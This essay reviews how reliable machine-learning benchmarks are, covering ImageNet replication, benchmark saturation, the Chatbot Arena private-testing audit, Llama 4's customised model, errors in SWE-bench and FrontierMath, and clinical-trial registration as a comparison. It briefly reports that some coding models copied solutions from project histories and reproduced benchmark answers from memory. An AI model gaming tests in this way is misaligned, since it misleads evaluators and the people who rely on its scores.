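In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether published models generalize to new images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, that people had uploaded in about the same years. Online workers judged whether each image matched its label, as they had for the original, and the team drew 10,000 images from those that passed. The team built a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10 in the same way, with two of its graduate students taking the place of the original student labelers. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new images. The results below are for some of the more than 60 ImageNet models they tested.

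| Model | Accuracy on original images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model scored lower, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model lost about as much as the field had gained in five years. Chance cannot explain these drops, since it would rarely move a score by more than one point on a test of 10,000 images.

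The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test images than older models did. If models had gradually been fitted to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers had seen the most scores. A model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with a little more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the old test.

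This argument has a gap, because if every model's score were inflated by the same amount, the result would look the same as a harder test. Kaggle's prediction contests offer a way to close it. As in the Netflix competition, the organisers pick the winner using separate test data from the same source as the data behind the running leaderboard, so a contestant's score should not fall because the final data are harder. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) summarises a study of about a hundred of these contests, which found little sign that contestants had overfitted to the leaderboard data.

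The two results support each other well, although Recht, a leading defender of benchmark culture, worked on the ImageNet one. But they don't show what happens to a comparison when researchers choose every model's settings by looking at test scores. This practice is common, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated its effect.

### Sound rankings and misleading scores

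A harder test lowers every model's score but mostly preserves the ranking. On ImageNet, for example, the linear relation multiplies every score by 1.11 and subtracts 20.2, which cannot change which of two models is ahead. Points gained from reusing the test also cancel out in the comparison if both models benefited equally.

Hardt therefore treats rankings, not scores, as the main thing benchmarks produce. These rankings hold up surprisingly well across datasets. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

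This result shows that progress on ImageNet was real despite years of test reuse. It also answers part of the validity critique, because model designs that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were usually better at classifying other photographs. But it weakens claims about absolute ability. If a model's accuracy can drop 11 points on a new set of similar pictures, beating human accuracy by one or two points is very little evidence about how people and machines compare in general.

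The replication does not refute the statistical critics' best point. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original images, but the two tied at 72.2 on the new ones, and NASNet moved from fourth place to first. The order held well between models that were years apart, but much less well between close rivals, which are the ones a results table separates with bold type. The replication does not answer the comparison critique either, because a badly tuned baseline will probably do badly on both the old images and the new.

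Model rankings are stable in image classification, but that stability does not carry over to language models. Dehghani and colleagues showed that the winner on SuperGLUE depends on which tasks are included. Hardt treats tasks as voters to explain why any benchmark that combines many tasks has this problem.

Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4. Model B comes second, second and first, for a total of 5, so A wins. Now two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B now wins, though neither A nor B has changed.

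Language models are also trained on huge amounts of web text, so nobody outside the developer knows how much a model has trained on material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. This uneven preparation breaks the assumption that every model benefited equally, which made the old rankings trustworthy. One possible fix is to give all models the same extra training on the task before scoring them.

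### How a worn-out test gets replaced

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks, using the gap between the best model and the fifth best. They divided that gap by its standard error to get R and defined saturation as exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top five models are practically tied and near 0 when they are clearly apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, meaning a value of at least 0.7.

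The count of saturated benchmarks depends on an unusual choice. Akhtar and colleagues did not want a few enormous benchmarks to dominate, so they calculated the standard error as if each one had only the square root of its actual number of items. For example, a benchmark might have 10,000 items, with the best model scoring 91% and the fifth best 89%. Treated as 100 items, it gets a high saturation of about 0.80. With all 10,000 items counted, its saturation is practically zero, because a two-point gap on that many items is statistically significant. When the team counted every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order changed little. So the study is a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are saturated.

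Its findings about the causes of saturation are modest. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with secret test data did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four of them, too few to support a conclusion. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation is calculated.

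Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation can be good news. If a benchmark is a valid test of a skill and every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models have mastered that skill. Saturation alone therefore doesn't show whether a benchmark failed or served its purpose.

In either case the field usually responds by making a harder test. When models did too well on GLUE, its makers released SuperGLUE in 2019, and Microsoft made its announcement about human performance on SuperGLUE within two years. The cycle has become shorter. The research group Epoch AI added the hardest tier to FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, and leading models had saturated that tier by September 2026.

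When critics show that a benchmark is too easy, contains errors or has leaked into training data, researchers often agree and build a better one. OpenAI found, for example, that some problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Researchers treat such flaws as problems with the particular test and go on ranking models by their scores on the next one. Akhtar and colleagues recommend remedies such as larger tests, regular updates and rules for retiring tests, but these would also keep that practice going.

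The arrangement corrects real errors, and critics who want better tests often get them. But a harder benchmark doesn't address the objection of critics who oppose choosing ideas by score at all, though its release can look like a reply to them.

### Keeping the peace

Alexander Campolo, a geographer at Durham University, argues in *State-of-the-Art* (2025) that benchmarking "pacifies" the bitter quarrels that were normal in the history of artificial intelligence, and he thinks this is another reason benchmarks persist. Two groups with incompatible theories can both accept that one system made fewer errors and go back to work without settling which theory is right.

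Campolo draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who found that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis because political opponents attacked its judgement, not because engineers naturally liked numbers. Speech researchers were in a similar position after Pierce's attack. To explain why they soon tested themselves so often, Campolo cites Liberman, who compared the cycle of training and testing to a gambling game and called it "addictive" because each round gives a quick and unambiguous result.

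Campolo offers this as a hypothesis in a short commentary, without measurements. It fits what happened in speech recognition, and it would explain why the four kinds of critique are received so differently. Asking whether a score measures understanding, or whether the field should want high scores at all, reopens arguments that the benchmark had let everyone set aside, while asking for standard deviations does not.

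A field that agrees quickly may also be more likely to agree on the wrong answer. In a 2007 study using formal models of scientific communities, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that groups whose members are in close contact agree sooner, while more loosely connected groups are more likely to agree on the right answer. Frictionless sharing puts nearly everyone in the field in contact.

### Ideas that lose before they are useful

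The most ambitious argument of this kind is *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), by Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and ten colleagues, including Peter Norvig, who co-wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. They accept that benchmarking was a good choice and ask what its drawbacks are.

Their key term, exaptation, comes from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another, like the jaw bones of early mammals that became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses. The calculation used to train modern neural networks first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis, written in Finnish, on how rounding errors build up in a computation. The calculation became widely used in machine learning only after 1986.

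An idea can find a second use only if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder because a new approach must immediately compete with methods that have years of tuning, software and training recipes behind them. Researchers published an early neural approach to translation in 1997, but older statistical systems had the best scores until about 2014. The first paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, also appeared in 2014. It did not claim better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough. The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax".

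Critics respond to the objection that benchmark-driven research does not look broken, since it produced modern language models and AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their first answer is that benchmark-driven research benefited from earlier work by others. Neural networks were available in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them through long periods when the field had moved on, including the years when support vector machines did better on the benchmarks.

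In LeCun's 1998 results on MNIST, neural networks made fewer errors than the support vector machine, with the help of extra distorted training images. So benchmark scores were not the only reason researchers left neural networks, and LeCun kept making the case for them partly with a benchmark. In 2012, a benchmark result changed researchers' minds about them. Selected cases of neglected ideas that later succeeded are also weak evidence that benchmarks hold ideas back, because each of these ideas survived under the system that supposedly threatened it.

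Their second answer is better. Benchmarks earned their reputation on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. Researchers increasingly want systems that are also safe, interpretable and in line with human values, and people have to work out through argument what those words mean. Years of experience taught researchers that a higher ImageNet score usually meant a better vision system, but they have no such experience with safety scores. If they settle early on one measure, they may get very good at the wrong thing. The evidence for stable rankings comes largely from sorting photographs and from prediction contests, so it gives no reason to expect stable rankings for these newer goals.

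The other objection is that nobody can observe an idea that was never developed, so no evidence could count against the claim that the tax exists. Lotfi and colleagues grant that they can't name the lost ideas, but reply that conservationists can't name which vanished species would have been useful either, and most people still accept the case for protecting biodiversity. They add that the narrowing itself is visible, citing an analysis of 110,000 papers that found the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing.

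The comparison with species supports their case less than they suggest. Biologists can count extinctions, but nobody keeps a list of abandoned research ideas. Unlike an extinct species, an abandoned idea usually survives in print and somebody can pick it up again, as happened with the Finnish thesis. The field mostly loses time and the people who would have pursued the idea, so the tax is better understood as a delay.

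Delays are easier to study than losses, but they have several causes. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that slow computers and a shortage of data delayed neural translation, as did the lack of a fair hearing. They also concede that industry and the cost of computing helped narrow the range of topics. Benchmarks can't be the only cause, because rival methods coexisted under them for a long time before 2012.

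Their reply to the invisibility objection therefore justifies some precautions, such as setting aside money and publication space for work that no current test can score, but it doesn't establish how much to set aside. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if they are wrong, the field wastes a little effort, and if they are right, it may be discarding what it most needs. That reasoning holds when being wrong would waste little, but a researcher deciding whether to spend five years on an unfashionable idea risks much more than the field does.

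## How do companies' interests affect which critiques are heeded?

Companies also use benchmark scores as advertising. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced that one of them beat rivals from OpenAI and Google on many widely reported benchmarks. His announcement, reprinted by the software developer Simon Willison, also gave a score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by website visitors' votes. Journalists follow these scores too, and The Wall Street Journal has called the Arena the AI industry's obsession.

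People who choose models for their own work also read benchmark scores. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* summarises interviews in which practitioners in universities, product teams and public policy all used benchmarks to compare models. Some rules also refer to tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treated skill at software tasks as a key part of its "Medium" risk level for models that act on their own, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Companies act as if a higher rank were worth a lot in sales or investment, though nobody seems to have measured this.

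A flaw in a benchmark helps some companies and hurts others. A company that leads has little reason to question the ranking, while one that trails, or whose models the flaw underrates, has a reason to pay for an audit. The benchmark's owner needs people to trust the scores, but may also need the leading companies to keep taking part.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π and assumes that chatbot i beats chatbot j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). The published scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

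The design met several of the critics' demands. Visitors keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test set to memorise. People judge the answers, and the leaderboard has error ranges.

In 2024 researchers at Cohere, a company that sells language models, noticed that the Arena was showing one of their models to visitors less often than rival models. When they asked the organisers why, they learned that some companies were testing several versions of a model in private. They began an audit with colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

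Those records did not include the private models. To find them, the team collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. If a model consistently named the same company, the team assigned it to that company. The method is approximate, and the team published its guesses so that companies could correct them. By this count, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Companies could withdraw any version they did not like.

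### Why the best of many scores is too high

A model's measured score is its true strength plus some luck, because only a limited number of visitors vote on it. Suppose a company submits several identical copies of a model and publishes the highest score. Each copy's score is right on average, but the published score is too high on average because the company has picked the luckiest copy.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. For a model that wins about half of its battles, the standard error of its score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The luckiest of 10 copies should be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the luckiest of 50 about 2.2. (This ignores ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' strength.)

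| Identical copies tested | Expected excess, 1,000 votes per copy | Expected excess, 3,000 votes per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

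In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, correctly replied that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary statistical noise. But a company can exploit that noise when it can choose among many scores.

LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the team had chosen for the curve determined the result. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is believable, and luck alone cannot produce a gain of 100 points.

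Larger gains are possible if the versions really differ in quality. LMArena considers that a benefit because the Arena then helps companies find their best model. It also argues that any gain from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If luck adds 22 points to a model's score over 1,000 private votes, only about 5 or 6 of those points remain after 3,000 new votes. But companies announce scores on launch day. At the time, the Arena listed a pretested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a score could be based entirely on votes cast before the release.

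Private testing also gives companies data, because each battle sends a visitor's question to the companies whose models answer it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% between them. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the Arena, and compared each with a Llama model of similar size on 500 difficult Arena questions. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the version with no Arena data did slightly better than the others.

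LMArena objected that this experiment used a language model as the judge instead of people. Singh and colleagues had chosen the question set because its rankings closely match those of the Arena's human voters, so the objection casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion. The experiment does not show that any company trained on the data in this way.

### Llama 4 and the votes of strangers

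Meta announced an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The version Meta released for download was different. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, which showed that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

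Within about a week, the Arena had tested the version that people could download. It ranked below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were already months old, and TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it in 32nd place. In its defence, Meta said that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, despite its title, that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its customised model as experimental.

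The fall was too large to be luck, and Meta had found a style that visitors liked. This supports critics of the leaderboard's validity more than critics of its statistics, because visitors' votes measured something other than what most readers of the leaderboard wanted to know. The Arena still acted quickly, because the mismatch was easy to see and had embarrassed it.

### What the operators changed

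LMArena first replied to the audit that it published scores only for models that companies release publicly. Willison was disappointed because this did not address the audit's point about choosing the best of many private results. LMArena's longer rebuttal disputed several facts, but the two sides often disagreed less than it seemed. LMArena wrote that open models had 40.9% of the battles, while the audit gave about 9%, but the audit's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding its separate figure for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, brings the total to 38.6%.

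They also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the Arena, had published rules that allowed companies to test an unreleased model anonymously and withdraw it. LMArena promised to state explicitly in future rules that every provider may test several versions, which suggests that the old rules had left this unclear.

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes: no withdrawal of scores, a cap on private versions, equal removal rates for open and closed models, fairer sampling, and a public list of removed models. The Arena now keeps the public list. It partly met the request for fairer sampling in July 2025, when it began giving less weight to each battle involving a frequently shown model. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that this widened the error ranges and produced more ties. The new weighting corrects the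 scores but does not reduce the extra data that a frequently shown model collects.

The operators did not accept the other three. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions and withdraw them, and the Arena still reports those results only to the company. Retirement still depends on whether newer, cheaper or better models exist, and is not balanced between open and closed models. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed the simpler solution of releasing all the data to everyone, but the Arena releases only a fraction of it.

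The Arena did add rules to prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Since September 2025 it has marked a pretested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. A company that wants a score for an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will publish, and the model must stay available for at least 30 days. The leaderboard also shows a plausible range of ranks for each model.

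The Arena adopted the changes that protect its credibility and declined those that would force companies to publish their bad results. The operators say they declined the latter because they list only models the public can use. They also have a commercial reason, although outsiders can't tell how much it matters. Companies bring their unreleased models to the Arena voluntarily and could stop, and by 2026 the operators were using the changelog to explain new scoring methods to "the community and our customers".

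The audit did its authors no harm. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, with an abstract that refers to "one provider" where the first version had named Meta. The audit also served the interests of Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. That interest is not a reason to dismiss the findings. Anyone can check some of them, such as each company's share of the battles, against public records, but most depended on testing private models or on collecting battles from the site over several months. An academic group without models on the Arena would probably not have noticed the problem, and could not have run the experiment with identical copies as easily.

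### Two tests that their owners audited

OpenAI has a mixed record with SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks each fix by running tests. The company found the original version unreliable, so it hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers soon reported scores on it in most of their major launches.

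In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name the problem never mentions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

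OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. All the models it examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory. This finding counted against OpenAI's own scores, which makes it more credible. The check for faulty problems was less balanced, because it covered only problems that a model had failed, so it could find tests that reject good answers but not tests that accept bad ones.

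OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken, and this time the audit also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the same week it withdrew the recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

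In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known, and Epoch AI's associate director apologised, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, but could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

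OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems does not seem to have helped its scores much. In the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five of the 20 hidden ones and three of the 28 others, though eight is too few to prove anything.

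A second and worse embarrassment for the benchmark came in May 2026, when Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a new version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors had probably survived for so long because the problems were secret. Hiding test data keeps answers out of training sets, as critics want, but it also means that fewer people can spot mistakes.

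### Who could change the test

Academic critics had found problems at least as serious in BLEU and in the small graph datasets such as Cornell, without the same effect.

| Test | Who could change it | Who looked bad | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 4 | Its operators | Meta and the operators | A new ranking within about a week |
| Chatbot Arena, private testing | Its operators | The operators and the largest companies | Some changes within five months; private testing continues |
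| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, for its own launches | OpenAI, which had selected the problems | OpenAI dropped it when it published the audit |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | A corrected version a month after the warning |
| BLEU | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Nearly every translation paper still used it in 2023 |
| Small graph datasets | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Their share of use kept growing after replacements appeared |

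Epoch could repair FrontierMath in a month because everybody who wanted a new score had to get it from Epoch. Nobody can withdraw BLEU in the same way, so thousands of authors would each have to stop using it, and the first to stop would face reviewers who expected it. Errors in FrontierMath also reflect on Epoch, whereas no single author looks worse than the rest for using a poor metric that almost every translation paper uses.

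These cases are not a fair sample, since tests that owners left alone go unreported. The SWE-bench and FrontierMath changes also began with the owners' own audits, so they show that owners can act quickly, not that they listen to outsiders. Owners may also be quicker to fix errors that hold scores down. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores, so it did not upset the developers who use them in announcements. In September 2026 the Arena changed one of its scores for AI agents because the old formula did not count the newest models' need for fewer corrections in their favor. Both changes fixed real errors, but the private-testing rule, which can push scores up, is still in place.

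### Money and impatient customers

Companies also pay for work that universities rarely can. The review of the original SWE-bench problems used three engineers per problem, for a total of about 5,100 reviews, and the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least another 800. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. The Arena's staff keep correcting biases that might have remained in an academic benchmark for years. In May 2026, for example, they found that visitors in one type of battle favoured the model on the left, and adjusted the scores.

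Customers can also punish a company for a misleading score faster than reviewers do, because they use the product. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that Claude 3.5 was one of the best models in everyday use at a time when it ranked much lower on the Arena. In the interviews that Koyejo describes, product teams often judged public benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, even when academics found them good enough for tracking research. A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot. Such direct testing probably explains why Llama 4's rank did Meta so little good. But companies have not given up leaderboards, and the Arena was still adding new models almost every day in October 2026.

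Regulators can't try out a model first in the same way, as Koyejo points out, and companies will optimise for whatever test a rule names. The direction of an error also matters more to regulators. A test that rejects correct answers makes a company's model look less impressive at launch, but under a policy like the Preparedness Framework it could make a capable model look less dangerous than it is. With SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's interest in higher scores and the public's interest in accurate warnings both favoured exposing the faulty tests. Those interests would diverge over a flaw that makes a model look safer than it is, and the model's maker would have little commercial reason to pay for the audit that finds it.

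## What changed research practice in medicine and genetics?

Leading medical journals had much the same power over clinical trialists as Epoch AI has over FrontierMath, and in 2004 they used it to change how trials begin. Around the same time, geneticists dropped an unreliable method, mainly because a better one had become affordable. Medical researchers also tried reforms that achieved much less, which are as informative as the successes.

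### Selective reporting and the journals' rule

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by assigning patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. Researchers can mislead readers with genuine data if they publish only part of it. A company may never publish a trial in which its drug did no better than the placebo. A team may also measure ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths, and present whichever came out well as its main result. If the treatment does nothing and the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

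Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and name its primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Anyone can then notice if they never report the results or if they change the primary outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline on reporting trials, dates calls for action on selective reporting back to about the mid-1980s. Congress ordered a public register in 1997, and it became ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2004 registration was still largely voluntary, and the registers held only a small proportion of trials.

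In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced in a joint editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration*, that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The journals included *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and teams with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them. Each entry had to give the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the planned number of participants and the source of funding.

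By acting together, the journals solved a coordination problem, where each party gains by changing only if enough others change too. A single journal with this rule would have risked losing important trials to its rivals. Once the most prestigious journals had the same rule, a team that refused to register its trial had few attractive places to publish.

Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalled that companies and researchers objected at first that registration would be burdensome and would help competitors, but they soon complied in large numbers. The timing suggests that they did so because of the rule, which set a date after which they could not publish without registering. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese register, found that registrations there peaked around the September 2005 deadline, as they did on ClinicalTrials.gov.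 The Japanese figure then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The deadline came about twenty years after the calls for reform had begun.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Registration should make positive results rarer, since researchers can no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They collected every large trial (costing more than $500,000 a year) of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the institute funded between 1970 and 2012, and divided the resulting 55 trials by publication date.

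| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 60% | 64% |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. Without a primary outcome on record, nearly half of the later teams might have announced a success, close to the 57% success rate of earlier years.

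This is a before-and-after comparison, though, and registration was not the only thing that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some rival explanations. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, as the last row shows, and publication bias is unlikely because the institute's large trials nearly always get published. They could not rule out others. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so an added drug had less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not support a causal claim.

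The dates in their list are another reason for caution. Thirteen of the 25 later trials came out before 2005, so the journals' rule cannot explain why those trials rarely found benefits. Twelve had received their first funding before 1997, when Congress ordered the register, so their teams could only have registered partway through. None of the 12 found a significant benefit. Registering late could still have stopped a team from changing its main outcome at the end, but something other than registration before the first patient enrolled must have contributed to the lack of benefits.

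Large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from across medicine, and 33 of them (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. By comparison, the 57% before 2000 looks suspiciously high and the 8% afterwards rather low, although the two sets of trials covered different treatments.

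### The letters that journals would not print

Trial registration is only partly effective if researchers can still change a trial's main outcome without anyone objecting. In late 2015, a team at Oxford compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with its original plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) gives the results for the 67 trials. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without telling readers that these were new.

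All five journals were listed as endorsing the CONSORT guideline, which allows researchers to change an outcome as long as they disclose it. Goldacre and colleagues found at least one undisclosed discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). This standard was strict, since one missing secondary outcome was enough to fail, and the team did not judge whether any change would have misled a doctor. In 13 trials, the report left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious failure.

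The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online |

Four of these journals, all except *BMJ*, had signed the 2004 editorial. Their editors gave several reasons for leaving the reports unchanged. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the register and the protocol, but Goldacre's team needed between one and seven hours per trial to do that. *JAMA* considered errors in a register mainly a matter for the people who ran the register. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance matters but "is not an altar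 at which to worship". They were right that a good reason to change a plan can emerge, but CONSORT already allows for that, and authors had disclosed only about one in seven of the new outcomes.

The journals that successfully enforced trial registration did not enforce its purpose, which was to make papers report the outcomes that had been registered. An editor can check for a registration number in seconds and routinely reject a paper without one. Comparing the reported outcomes with the registered ones can take most of a working day, and a journal that finds a discrepancy after publication has to correct a paper it has already approved.

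### A law with no fines

The journals' rule also does not bind researchers who never intend to publish. Congress covered them in 2007 with a law that required researchers to register more kinds of trials and submit a summary of the results, including harmful side effects, according to Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019). Results are normally due one year after the trial ends. The law effectively came into force only for trials whose results were due after January 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford tracker that monitors compliance because the government does not do so publicly.

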